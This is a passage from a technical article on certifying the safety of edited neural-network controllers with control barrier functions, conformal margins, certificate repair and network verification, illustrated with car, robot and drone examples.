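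The rule gives no margin for the one-state example, so it correctly certifies nothing. At x = 0 the command would change by r + 0.3, and between 0 and 1 the error can change three times as fast as the command. The rule would therefore require r ≥ 1.34 + 3(r + 0.3), which no positive r satisfies.

An edited network that sends its commands directly to the machine is an easier case, because its commands don't depend on r. Suppose runs of the old network give q = 0.1 m/s², β_T is 2, and the edit changes commands by at most m = 0.05 m/s². The engineer then checks the edited network against the robust condition with a margin of 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 m/s². For an edit to the last layer, the earlier bound on weight changes gives m.

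### What the guarantee promises

Suppose C is compact, every run starts in C, and the new policy is continuous and satisfies the robust condition throughout the region. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the engineer obtains a margin for which a new run stays in C for T seconds with probability at least 1 − α. The second probability is over the new run's random start alone. The calibration runs can also produce a margin that is too small, but this happens with probability at most δ.

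Each update has its own δ. With δ = 0.05, the failure probabilities of 19 updates add up to 0.95, leaving a confidence of only 5 per cent that all of them were valid. Reducing δ to 0.0025, a twentieth of that value, only doubles the minimum for α = 0.1, from 150 runs to 300, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of δ.

### Three case studies

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method in simulation on an inverted pendulum, a robot in a maze and a quadcopter. The robot steers past 17 round obstacles, and near them the model error rotates its velocity by up to 32 degrees. The table compares their corrected margin with three alternatives: the latest threshold without the correction, the first threshold kept throughout, and no margin.

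| Study | Margin | Final r | Runs with error within r | Stable or safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | corrected | 0.528 | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | latest threshold | 0.527 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum | first threshold | 0.527 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum | none | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Maze | corrected | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Maze | latest threshold | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Maze | first threshold | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
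| Maze | none | 0 | 0% | 26% |

Having a margin clearly mattered. The correction for policy changes had a smaller effect. In the maze, it raised the share of runs within the error bound above the 90 per cent target, but there were no collisions without it either. The robust condition assumes that the error always points in the worst direction, which apparently made it cautious enough to prevent collisions even when the error exceeded the uncorrected margin. The evidence that omitting the correction leads to accidents therefore comes from the one-state example, not from these two studies.

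In the quadcopter study, the old bound was too large. The drone had to fly down a corridor between columns, and a larger margin made it stop more sharply, which increased the model error. With the initial margin of 2, it tried to avoid the columns entirely. With the margin fixed at 0.671 after the first calibration, it got stuck partway. Repeated updates produced a margin that let the drone through while keeping the required distance. An engineer who never recalibrates after an edit may therefore lose performance as well as risk safety.

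### Where the constants come from

The correction needs Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics, which are assumed to be unknown. Some of these constants may follow from physical limits. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also let the engineer estimate β_T from data and subtract the probability of a bad estimate from the outer confidence.

A more serious difficulty is that β_T grows exponentially with the horizon. In the maze, the robot's basic controller is u = 0.6(goal − x), so L_π is at least 0.6. Far from the obstacles the robot moves at the commanded velocity, so L_u is at least about 1. Over the 12-second horizon, e^{ΛT} is then at least e^{7.2}, or about 1,300. Since the error near the obstacles depends strongly on the command, the formula would put κ far above 1. The paper instead lists κ = 0.3 as a parameter for the maze study, without deriving it from the Lipschitz constants. It likewise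 lists 0.8 for the pendulum and 0.6 for the quadcopter, both above the limit of 1/3 in the convergence proof.

The true sensitivity may well be small, because the basic controller draws all trajectories towards the goal, which brings neighbouring runs together. A Lipschitz constant ignores the sign, so using one counts this convergence as divergence. The value 0.3 could therefore be valid, but without a derivation or a statistical estimate, the guarantee for the maze is conditional on that value.

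The argument also assumes that the region Ω contains the true trajectories from every starting state under every policy the search might choose, including policies whose margins turn out to be too small. This is often what the engineer set out to prove, so the argument can become circular.

Running the edited controller itself avoids all these constants. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies the deployed policy from N independent runs, k of which enter the failure set. The probability that a new run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. After 300 runs without a failure, this gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of runs from the same distribution of starts are safe. The engineer needs no model, but has to run the edited controller 300 times before knowing whether it is safe, and again after the next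 edit. This is practical in a good simulator, but on a real car the calibration runs of the old controller are much easier to justify than these runs of the edited one.

### An error bound for every policy at once

An older approach avoids the dependence on the policy by bounding the error at all states and inputs simultaneously. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for each state and input. The uncertainty is small near past measurements and grows away from them. They assume a known factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

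‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖₁ ≤ βσ(x, u)

at every state and input and after every new measurement. Here f gives the next state, since the system runs in discrete time, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the components.

Given a Lyapunov function V with Lipschitz constant L_V, the next value of V is then at most V(μ) + L_V βσ. The computer checks this bound on a grid in which every state lies within τ of a grid point. At each grid point in the certified region, it requires

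V(μ) + L_V βσ < V(x) − Lτ, with L = L_V L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V.

The term Lτ covers the states between the grid points. If L_V = L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, then L = 4, and a grid with τ = 0.01 requires V to fall by more than 0.04 at each step. (No controller can pass where V is already below 0.04, so the test has to leave out a small region around the target.)

The check yields a list of state-command pairs for which V certainly decreases, independent of any policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues start with a policy that they assume is stable near the target. They then choose a policy that uses only listed pairs over the largest possible sublevel set of V. The system gathers new data only inside that set. These data reduce σ, which lengthens the list and allows a larger set. In their illustration, the set reached its full size after 30 measurements. They also optimised a neural-network policy for a simulated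 pendulum, which never fell over during learning.

The list can also be used to check an edited network. An engineer looks up the network's command at each grid point in the list and confirms that the network's Lipschitz constant is still at most L_π. An edit that commands something untried fails the check because σ is large there. The conformal margin did not protect against such edits.

This protection depends on β. If the Gaussian process is overconfident away from the data, the bound fails there, where it is needed. The size of the grid is also an obstacle. With τ = 0.01 and a range of 2 for each variable, two states need about 40,000 grid points, and six need more than 10¹⁶.

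### Staying safe while estimating a parameter

Often the engineer knows the form of the equations but not the value of some constant in them, such as a drag coefficient. Liu and colleagues consider systems of the form

x_{t+1} = f(x_t) − φ(x_t)ᵀθ + g(x_t)u_t + w_t,

where f, φ and g are known functions, θ is an unknown constant vector in a known bounded set, and w is a disturbance of size at most w̄. While the machine runs, an estimator maintains a set of parameters that must contain the true θ, together with a single best estimate from that set.

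Suppose the car's model leaves out a downhill slope that adds θ to its acceleration, with θ between 0 and 0.4 m/s². The disturbance w changes the speed by at most 0.01 m/s in each step of 0.1 s. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² for one step and slows by 0.38 m/s, then 0.1θ + w = 0.02, so θ must lie between 0.1 and 0.3 m/s². Further steps may narrow this range but cannot widen it.

The barrier test uses the best estimate and adds a margin for what remains unknown. For a function h that does not depend on θ, the predicted next value must satisfy

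h(predicted next state) ≥ h(x) − α(h(x) − ε²/(2λ)) + L_h w̄ + L_h‖φ(x)‖ε + (ε‖d‖ + ‖d‖²/2)/λ.

Here L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, ε is the largest distance from the estimate to any parameter still possible, d is the latest change in the estimate, and λ is a constant chosen by the designer. The term with w̄ accounts for the disturbance, and the next term accounts for error in the parameter estimate. The terms with λ account for updates to the estimate and are negligible when λ is large.

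If the first state lies far enough inside C to cover the initial estimation error, and every command passes the test, the machine stays safe at every step for every disturbance within the bound. This guarantee holds even if the estimate never converges to the true value. Better estimates only reduce the margin. Liu and colleagues also show that a state pushed out of the safe set moves back towards it if admissible inputs remain available.

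If h depends on θ, the test needs another margin term, and the guarantee applies to the safe set computed from the current estimate of θ. That set changes with the estimate and can differ from the one the true θ would give. This is harmless if every set the estimator might produce excludes the unsafe states.

The method needs no correction when the policy changes, because L_h‖φ(x)‖ε bounds the effect of a wrong parameter at every state, whichever controller brings the machine there. But it only works if the unknown term does not multiply the input. It can therefore handle an unknown slope, but not brakes of unknown strength or the one-state example, whose error is −(2 + x)u. It also requires θ to be constant, whereas the slope of a real road varies.

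An engineer who approves an edited network before deployment doesn't yet know which parameter estimates learning will produce, so she has to test the network against the whole initial parameter set. Learning relaxes the test only if the test runs during operation. In the paper, a safety filter runs the test at every step, and any controller can supply the proposed command.

Liu and colleagues simulate a car with a target speed of 30 m/s behind another travelling at 22 m/s. The follower's controller is given only ranges for the leader's speed (20 to 32 m/s) and the drag coefficient (0.1 to 0.6 kg/m). The barrier function is h = d − 1.8v − 0.5, where d is the gap. If the first estimates lie in the middle of these ranges, the test requires a predicted h of at least about 2.4 m at the next step, of which 1.1 m covers disturbances and the rest covers the unknown parameters. Once the estimates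 are exact, 1.1 m is enough. In the simulations, the adaptive controller kept to the distance limit only with the filter. A filter designed for the worst case was also safe, but it reacted later and braked harder from about 7 seconds on.

They report a numerical check that an admissible input exists at every state, even in the worst case. Their own figures cast doubt on this at the boundary, where h = 0. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the leader may be just as slow, full braking raises h by about 1.1 m in one step, but the worst-case condition requires an increase of about 3.6 m. The simulated car stayed safe, but the theorem requires an admissible input at every state, including those the simulations never reached.

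## What the workspace must satisfy

Several of the car's numbers hold only for speeds up to 20 m/s. The sensitivity of h to braking, v/4, is at most 5 in that range but reaches 7.5 at 30 m/s. Most guarantees have a similar limit, because functions such as v² have no finite Lipschitz constant over all states. Engineers therefore choose a closed and bounded region of states, called the workspace, compute the constants there, and assume that no trajectory leaves it. They also make assumptions about the shape and movement of obstacles inside the workspace and about how early the vehicle detects them.

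### Staying inside is a claim about the edited controller

Santa Cruz and colleagues assume in their repair problem that all trajectories stay in a compact workspace. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in its notation, which defines the dynamics as a map from a compact set S to itself. Both methods change an already certified system, so the assumption must also hold for the changed closed loop.

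Safety can fail even when the edited network passes every test inside the workspace. Suppose the workspace contains gaps up to 200 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. After an edit, the network accelerates at 1 m/s² until the gap is 150 m. With a = 0.5 this is admissible, since even at 150 m and 20 m/s the condition would allow an acceleration of 6 m/s². At shorter gaps, the network brakes as the condition requires at every speed up to 20 m/s. But a car that starts at 200 m and 20 m/s immediately exceeds 20 m/s, which takes it outside the workspace, and it reaches 22.4 m/s by the time the gap is 150 m. The tests did not cover that speed. If the network coasts above 22 m/s, the car hits the obstacle without returning to a checked state.

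The claim that trajectories stay in the workspace is itself an invariance claim about the edited closed loop, so assuming it to prove invariance is circular. Runs of the old controller that stayed inside the workspace don't justify the assumption.

One way to prove it is to give the edge of the workspace its own barrier function. For the speed limit, take h₂ = 20 − v. Its rate of change is u, so with a = 0.5 the condition is

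u ≥ −0.5(20 − v).

At 20 m/s this forbids any acceleration, and the edited network above fails. The other edges need no test because the gap never grows and the run ends when the car stops.

A first-exit argument shows, without circularity, that two barrier conditions that hold only near the workspace can keep the trajectory inside it. Suppose the network satisfies both conditions on an open region slightly larger than the part of C inside the workspace. While the trajectory is in that region, h and h₂ both stay non-negative. To leave the region, the trajectory would first have to make one of them negative, so it never leaves. The checks therefore have to extend slightly past the edge of that part of C. If C is itself compact, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume, one barrier function can replace the two.

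An engineer can also prove confinement with a reachable set. In discrete time, the engineer starts from a set inside the workspace, where the constants are valid, and uses them to over-approximate the set of next states. If the over-approximation also lies inside the workspace, the constants are valid for another step. The proof covers as many steps as the computation does. A cruder bound, based only on actuator limits, holds after every edit. For example, if the engine can accelerate the car by at most 2 m/s², a car that starts at 10 m/s stays within 20 m/s for five seconds, whatever the network commands.

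Finally, hardware such as a speed governor or a robot arm's end stops may confine the system. The model must then include what the hardware does at the limit, because an arm that hits its stop loses its speed almost instantly. Simulators can hide this issue. In Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated control tasks, the code clips the pendulum's speed at a maximum that a real pendulum doesn't have.

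### Corners

*Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) considers only safe sets with smooth boundaries, but obstacles such as pillars and parked cars have corners.

The simplest fix is to enclose the obstacle in a smooth shape. For a square pillar 2 m wide, the smallest enclosing disc covers 57 per cent more area than the pillar. The curve x⁴ + y⁴ = 2 also passes through the four corners but encloses only 31 per cent more area than the pillar. A disc is unsuitable for long obstacles. The smallest one around a wall 10 m long and 1 m thick covers eight times the wall's area and may block the doorway beside it.

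If the corner stays in the model, the set of admissible inputs may not be convex. Suppose a robot moves in the plane with x' = u, and an obstacle fills the quadrant where both coordinates are negative. At the corner, the velocities (1, −3) and (−3, 1) are both safe, because each makes one coordinate positive, but their average, (−1, −1), drives the robot into the obstacle. Blending safe commands from an old and a new network can therefore be unsafe at a corner, although it is safe when the dynamics are control-affine and h is smooth.

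### Conditions that no input satisfies together

With several obstacles, each one contributes a condition, and the conditions can conflict. Suppose the car is at 50 m and 20 m/s, so it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. A truck follows 12 m behind at a steady 20 m/s. To keep at least two seconds from a rear collision at current speeds, the engineer adds

h_r = q − 2(20 − v),

where q is the gap to the truck. At this moment h_r = 12 and h_r' = −2u. With a = 0.5, the second condition is −2u ≥ −6, so the car may brake at 3 m/s² at most. Each condition has admissible inputs, but no input satisfies both.

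No network can pass the test at this state, so a failure there is not evidence that the edit is faulty. Raising a to 0.7 in the rear condition would allow braking up to 4.2 m/s², but if the car brakes at 4 m/s², the conflict returns after 0.04 seconds. The conflict here is physical, because a truck that never brakes will hit any car that stops in front of it. In other cases, the conflict arises only because the engineer chose the barrier functions separately, and a smaller certified set, in which the vehicle reacts earlier, removes it.

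*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) derives sufficient conditions for a quadratic program with several CBFs to have a solution. An engineer testing an edited network does not need to check these conditions if the network's own command satisfies all the program's constraints at every state, because that command proves the constraints are compatible.

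### Obstacles that move, and sensors that err

If the obstacle rolls towards the car at w metres per second, the gap closes at v + w. On the boundary of C the car must then brake at

u ≥ 4(1 + w/v).

For w = 1, the required deceleration is 4.2 m/s² at 20 m/s. It reaches the brake limit of 5 m/s² at 4 m/s, and below that speed h is no longer a CBF. The difficulty is real, since a parked car can do nothing about an obstacle that keeps rolling towards it. Subtracting 5 m from h solves the problem if the obstacle can travel at most 5 m in total, but a bound on its speed alone is not enough. Where other vehicles choose their own paths, even such bounds may be unavailable, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cite work that puts statistical prediction sets for uncontrolled agents into the CBF condition.

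Measurement errors have two effects. The first is on h. If the measured gap may be 0.5 m too large and the measured speed 0.5 m/s too low, the engineer has to evaluate h at the worst case. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, the certified set then begins at a measured gap of

0.5 + 20.5²/8 = 53.0 m instead of 50 m.

The second effect of measurement error is to change the network's command, which is computed from the measurement. For example, a network might brake 0.45 m/s² harder for each additional m/s of measured speed. If it commands 4.2 m/s² at 50 m and 20 m/s, it passes the test there. If the speed reading is 0.5 m/s too low, it commands 3.98 m/s² in the same true state and fails. An edit that makes the network steeper increases this error in the command, even if it leaves the command at that state unchanged when the measurement is exact. The slack has to cover the network's Lipschitz constant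 times the measurement error.

### Why some safe states never reach the goal

A robot with dynamics x' = u heads for a goal on the far side of a round obstacle, passing on the left from some starting states and on the right from others. Under a continuous controller with unique trajectories, a small change in the starting state changes the path only slightly, so each of these two sets of starting states is open. A connected arc behind the obstacle that contains states from both sets cannot be covered by them, because they are disjoint and open. So from at least one state on the arc, the robot passes on neither side and never reaches the goal.

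Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon analysed this obstruction in 1990 for navigation functions, which are smooth functions whose downhill direction leads to the goal. They showed that each obstacle introduces at least one saddle point, where the gradient is zero. *Motion planning and stabilization of nonholonomic systems using gradient flow approximations* (2023) uses such functions in a bounded workspace with open holes for the obstacles.

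The Poincaré–Hopf theorem explains the count. The index of an equilibrium in the plane is the number of turns the velocity vector makes along one circuit of a small loop around it. The index is 1 for a stable equilibrium and −1 for a saddle. If the velocity points inwards along the whole boundary of a region, the indices of the equilibria inside add up to the region's Euler characteristic, which is 1 − N for a disc with N holes. With one obstacle, the total is 0. The goal contributes 1, so the other equilibria must contribute −1 in total, and there must be at least one. On the outer boundary, the inward-pointing condition is the confinement requirement again.

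De Sa and Ames prove that a compact safe set whose Euler characteristic is not zero must contain an equilibrium even if the velocity only runs along the boundary in places. They add a small inward velocity, apply the theorem and let the addition shrink to zero. The result can also rule out safety margins. Take the system

x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, x₃' = x₂u₁ − x₁u₂,

which Roger Brockett used in 1983 to show that some systems have no continuous stabilising controller. Suppose that a continuous controller pushed the state strictly inwards over the whole surface of a solid ball. Subtracting a tiny constant velocity (0, 0, ε) would leave the field pointing inwards, so at some state the controller would have to produce exactly the velocity (0, 0, ε). That is impossible, because u₁ = u₂ = 0 makes x₃' zero. The ball can still be invariant, for instance if the controller always commands zero, but no continuous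 controller can satisfy the robust CBF condition on it with a positive margin r.

Published methods have run into this limit. In 2016 Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana proposed control Lyapunov–barrier functions, which combine V and h in one function, to reach a target while avoiding a bounded unsafe set. Braun and Kellett (2020), in *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”*, proved that the functions used there cannot exist, so the original examples violate the method's assumptions. *New Results on Finite-Time Stability* (2018), which steers a vehicle around one disc-shaped obstacle with continuous feedback, allows for the limit by excluding a thin tube from its bound on the barrier function's gradient. The tube surrounds the ray that starts at the obstacle's centre and points away from the goal.

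### An edit that creates a trap

A ReLU network without memory is a continuous controller, so fine-tuning can move the stuck states or make them much worse, but it cannot remove them.

Put the goal at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 at (0, 3). The network commands the velocity −(kx₁, x₂), where k sets how fast the robot corrects its sideways position, and a safety filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the CBF condition. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the network commands motion straight into it, the filter cancels the command, and the robot stands still. Now let the robot touch the obstacle at an angle φ from the top. The filter leaves only the motion along the boundary, and the robot slides towards the top if

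1.5(k − 1) cos φ > 3.

For k = 2 this never holds, so the robot slides off on either side and gets stuck only if it starts exactly behind the obstacle. An edit that raises k to 6 makes it hold for every φ below 66°, so the robot slides to the top from both sides and stays there. Both versions are equally safe, and testing the barrier condition alone cannot distinguish them. Sensor noise would soon push the robot off its equilibrium with k = 2, but not with k = 6.

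The obstacle comes from *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020), which found the same trap in the quadratic program that combines a CLF and a CBF. With V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2, even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, fails to reach the origin. For x' = u and a convex V, the paper proves that an equilibrium on the boundary is asymptotically stable if H_V − cH_h is positive definite, where H_V and H_h are the Hessians of V and h, and c is the constant for which ∇V = c∇h at the equilibrium.

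At the top of this obstacle c = 3, so the matrix has entries 6 − 3 = 3 along the boundary and 1 − 3 = −2 away from it. The matrix is not positive definite, so the theorem does not cover the example that illustrates it. The trap is still stable, because the barrier condition controls the motion towards the obstacle and stability depends only on the curvature along the boundary.

They remove the trap by letting the controller rotate V around the goal, so that the gradients of V and h never align near the obstacle. Every trajectory in their simulations then reached the origin. Their theorem guarantees safety and no equilibria on the boundary, but not convergence from every start. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, call a CLF and a CBF compatible if together they create no stable equilibrium other than the goal. They derive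 sufficient conditions for compatibility in linear systems and some systems without drift. The term also commonly means that one input can satisfy both conditions at each state. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give conditions under which a compatible pair is guaranteed to exist.

Adding memory to the controller avoids the obstruction. A robot that stores its choice of side, and switches only when the other side is clearly better, never stalls behind the obstacle. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) and *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* both use switching feedback of this general kind. The safety proof must also cover the switches.

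How much a trap matters depends on the task. A delivery robot stuck in one can call for help. But a spacecraft docking with another must reach the right orientation as well as avoid a collision, or the mission fails, as Tan and Dimarogonas point out in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*.

### Repairing a certificate when an obstacle appears

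The workspace can also change after certification, for example when someone leaves a pallet in a warehouse aisle. The old certificate B does not account for the pallet, and the old policy may steer the system into it. Lv and colleagues, who work in discrete time, repair the certificate and the policy only near the new obstacle.

They first draw a box around the obstacle, by default five times as wide as the obstacle in each dimension. Outside the box, the old policy and B stay in force. Inside it, a local policy and a local certificate B_new take over. B_new must be at most zero wherever the system can enter the box, positive on the obstacle, and satisfy

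B_new(next state) ≤ λ′B_new(x)

at every other state in the box, with λ′ between 0 and 1. The original B satisfies the same kind of inequality with its own constant λ. The combined certificate equals B outside the box and αB_new inside, where α is a positive scaling factor.

The two pieces also have to fit together where trajectories cross between them:

α · max B_new (just after entry) ≤ λ · min B (just before entry),

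max B (just after exit) ≤ αλ′ · min B_new (just before exit).

Suppose λ = 0.5 and λ′ = 1. If B is at least −2 just before entry and B_new is at most −0.4 just after, the first condition requires α ≥ 2.5. If B_new is at least −0.8 just before exit and B is at most −3 just after, the second requires α ≤ 3.75, so α = 3 satisfies both. Safety follows from the weaker condition that B_new ≤ 0 after every entry and B ≤ 0 after every exit, because the proof uses only the sign of the certificate. An engineer whose repair fails the published conditions could still establish safety by checking these signs.

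Reachability analysis gives the states at which crossings happen. The conditions must hold for crossings at any future step, and a finite-horizon reachable set would leave them unproved for crossings after the horizon.

The repair proceeds in three stages, each more expensive than the one before:

1. Keep the policy and change only the last layer of the certificate. An affine map aligns the new box with a region certified earlier, so that B_new can reuse the features learned there. The conditions, checked on a grid with Lipschitz margins, are then linear in the last-layer weights, and a linear program finds suitable weights or shows that none exist within a set size limit.
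2. Adjust the local policy by gradient steps that reduce the remaining violations, and solve the linear program again after each step.
3. Retrain the local policy and the local certificate from scratch, inside the box only.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small simulated systems. Global retraining, which they allowed two hours per attempt, succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the systems.

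| System | Global retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83–86 s |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Where retraining also succeeded, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this is the mean of three ratios, which range from 3.5 to 26. The baseline retrained from scratch, so the figure doesn't show how local repair compares with fine-tuning the old network.

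The first stage failed on the first obstacle in every system, presumably because the original policy had never learned to avoid anything there. It then handled 15 of the 16 later obstacles on its own, reusing the policy and certificate from the previous repair. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 per cent lower than the original policy's.

The size of the box strongly affects whether repair succeeds and how long it takes. When the margin around the obstacle was 0.6 times the default, all three stages failed on all four systems. At 0.8 times, repair still failed on B1 and B2. A small box probably leaves the local policy too little room to steer around the obstacle. Repair takes longer with a large box. At 1.4 times the default margin, the mountain car and the pendulum needed local retraining, which took 403 and 863 seconds respectively.

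They also compared repair with shielding, in which a monitor checks the controller's actions while the system runs and overrides unsafe ones. In 200 runs for each of the first three obstacle configurations, the repaired systems always succeeded. Shielding succeeded in 97 per cent of runs in the worst case, B1 with three obstacles, and in 99 or 100 per cent elsewhere. Its total computing time was higher in every case, for example 573 seconds against 96 in that worst case. However, repair takes computing time only once, while shielding adds it on every run. At the reported rates, repair takes less total time after between 33 and 180 runs, so shielding suits short-lived obstacles. Lv and colleagues make the same distinction between persistent and temporary changes.

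The guarantee assumes that perception has found the obstacle and reported its full extent. The reported times are measured from detection. The method does not treat perception or model error separately, though a known bound on either could be used to enlarge the obstacle or the margins. The starting states must lie outside the box, and no single step may lead from one repaired box directly into another. Overlapping obstacles must be treated as one larger obstacle.

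Timing is the hardest of these requirements for a moving vehicle. At 20 m/s, the braking car must detect an obstacle at least 50 m away to be in C. If it also had to wait 14 seconds for a repaired certificate, it would travel another 280 m. The method therefore fits machines that can stop and wait, or that travel the same route many times, such as the mining and inspection robots that Lv and colleagues have in mind.

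## Checking an edited neural network over every state

The barrier and Lyapunov tests each check an inequality at a single state, but a certified set contains infinitely many states. To cover the states she doesn't evaluate, an engineer needs either a limit on how fast the tested quantity can change from one state to another or a bound that holds over whole regions.

### A grid with a Lipschitz margin

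The car's slack is v(k − 4)/4 + 0.5h, where k is the network's command. Suppose the edited network's command stays between 0 and 5 m/s² and changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of gap and 0.45 m/s² per m/s of speed. At speeds up to 20 m/s, the slack then changes by at most 1 m/s per metre of gap and 5.75 m/s per m/s of speed.

The engineer lays a grid over gaps up to 200 m, with a point every 0.2 m and every 0.05 m/s. No state is more than 0.1 m and 0.025 m/s from a grid point, so the slack between points is at most

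0.1 × 1 + 0.025 × 5.75 ≈ 0.24 m/s

lower than at the nearest point. If the slack is at least 0.25 m/s at every grid point in and just around C, it is positive at every state of C. The full grid has about 400,000 points, which a computer evaluates in about a second.

No network can pass this test at speeds under 1 m/s, because even full braking on the boundary gives a slack of only v/4, which is less than the required 0.25 m/s. At these speeds, the engineer can check the braking command directly. Braking at 4 m/s² or more keeps h from falling, and this check requires a margin of only 0.02 m/s².

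The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of state variables n. If each variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the slack changes at a rate of at most 10 in each, then on a grid with spacing w the slack can drop by up to 5nw between points. A slack of 0.5 therefore allows w = 0.1/n, which gives (10n)ⁿ points. The times below assume a million evaluations per second.

| States | Points, slack 0.5 | Time | Time, slack 0.25 |
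|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | under 1 ms | 2 ms |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 3 s | 41 s |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 13 hours | 35 days |
| 8 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 53 years | 14,000 years |

An edit that halves the slack multiplies the work by 2ⁿ, as does a Lipschitz constant twice as large as necessary. The easiest sound constant to compute is the product of the layers' weight norms, but it is often many times too large. The engineer also has to recompute the constant after every edit, because one estimated from samples or kept from the old network can't be used to prove anything about the new one.

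### Bounding the network over a box

Suppose that along the boundary of C, at speeds from 15 to 20 m/s, the edited network's command is

k = 4.2 + 0.3 max(0, v − 16) − 0.3 max(0, v − 18).

The command is 4.2 m/s² up to 16 m/s, rises to 4.8 m/s² at 18 m/s and stays there, so it always exceeds the required 4 m/s². A verifier has to prove this without plotting the function.

Interval arithmetic passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 4 and the second's between 0 and 2, so the command is at least 4.2 + 0 − 0.6 = 3.6. This bound is valid but too low to prove anything, because it combines the first neuron's output at 15 m/s with the second's at 20 m/s.

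Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the range at 17.5 m/s. Below that speed, the second neuron is inactive, and the bound is 4.2. Above it, the first neuron's output is at least 1.5, and the bound is 4.2 + 0.45 − 0.6 = 4.05. Both halves pass, so the proof is complete after one split.

Another way is to replace each neuron with straight lines that bound it, which preserves the dependence on v. This is the idea behind CROWN, a widely used bounding method. Between 15 and 20 m/s,

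max(0, v − 16) ≥ 0.4(v − 16) and max(0, v − 18) ≤ 0.4(v − 15).

Substituting these gives k ≥ 4.2 + 0.12(v − 16) − 0.12(v − 15) = 4.08, and the terms in v cancel. No split is needed. In larger networks, verifiers use both techniques and split only the boxes whose bounds are too loose.

The required braking varies from state to state inside C, but within a small box of states the engineer can use the highest requirement throughout. In the box from 60 to 61 m and from 19.5 to 20 m/s, the highest requirement is 3 m/s², at 60 m and 20 m/s. Any network that brakes at 3 m/s² or more throughout the box passes. This test is somewhat conservative, since only 2.6 m/s² is needed at 61 m and 19.5 m/s.

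### Exact answers from a solver

A solver can search for a violation directly. To encode a neuron y = max(0, z) whose input lies between l < 0 and m > 0, mixed-integer programming adds a variable b that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ mb, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

These constraints force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The minimum of the example's command under such constraints is exactly 4.2. Because N undecided neurons can produce up to 2^N combinations, solvers first use bounds to decide as many neurons as possible.

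Satisfiability solvers for nonlinear arithmetic also accept the equations of motion. Zhao and colleagues use one to search for a state that violates any of the barrier certificate's conditions. If the solver proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. Their controller networks have one hidden layer of 5 neurons, and their barrier networks have one of 10 neurons. For a steered car, the first pair of networks failed the check, but fine-tuning with a margin of 0.01 on the decrease condition produced a pair that passed.

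A large margin in B' doesn't always make the proof easier. If the state moves at speed 20 and the gradient of B has length 1, a velocity at 91° to the gradient gives B' = −0.35, which seems like a large margin. But an error of just over one degree in the solver's approximation of the gradient can reverse the sign. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a training term that enlarges the angle between the velocity and the gradient.

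### When the barrier is itself a network

If h is a formula that the engineer trusts, such as p − v²/8, the engineer only needs to check the edited controller. If h is a trained network, the engineer must also show that h is negative at every unsafe state, since otherwise C contains some unsafe states. That part of the proof remains valid after every edit to the controller.

If a controller passes the test everywhere, then h is a CBF. If no controller has passed yet, the engineer can prove separately that h is a CBF.

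Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, combine bound propagation with branch and bound to prove both properties. For each box they compute ranges for h, for its gradient and for the velocity under a suitable input. They then find the lowest value of

∇h · x' + γh

with each factor anywhere in its own range. If it is negative, they split the box and try again, down to a minimum size. The bound is loose because it combines a gradient from one corner of the box with a velocity from another. To check an edited controller, one would use the range of its commands in place of the suitable input. They allow the range of the velocity to come from Taylor models or from sampling, but sampled extremes can miss the true ones, so only a range that is certain to contain every velocity gives a proof.

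A trained barrier often satisfies its conditions in only part of the workspace. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, January 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for a part where the proof works. The algorithm treats discrete-time systems and uses the opposite sign convention, so B ≤ 0 marks the certified side. It requires the closed loop to be a ReLU network and B to have a single hidden layer.

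1. Split the safe region into boxes, and use CROWN to keep those in which B is certain to be at most zero after the next step.
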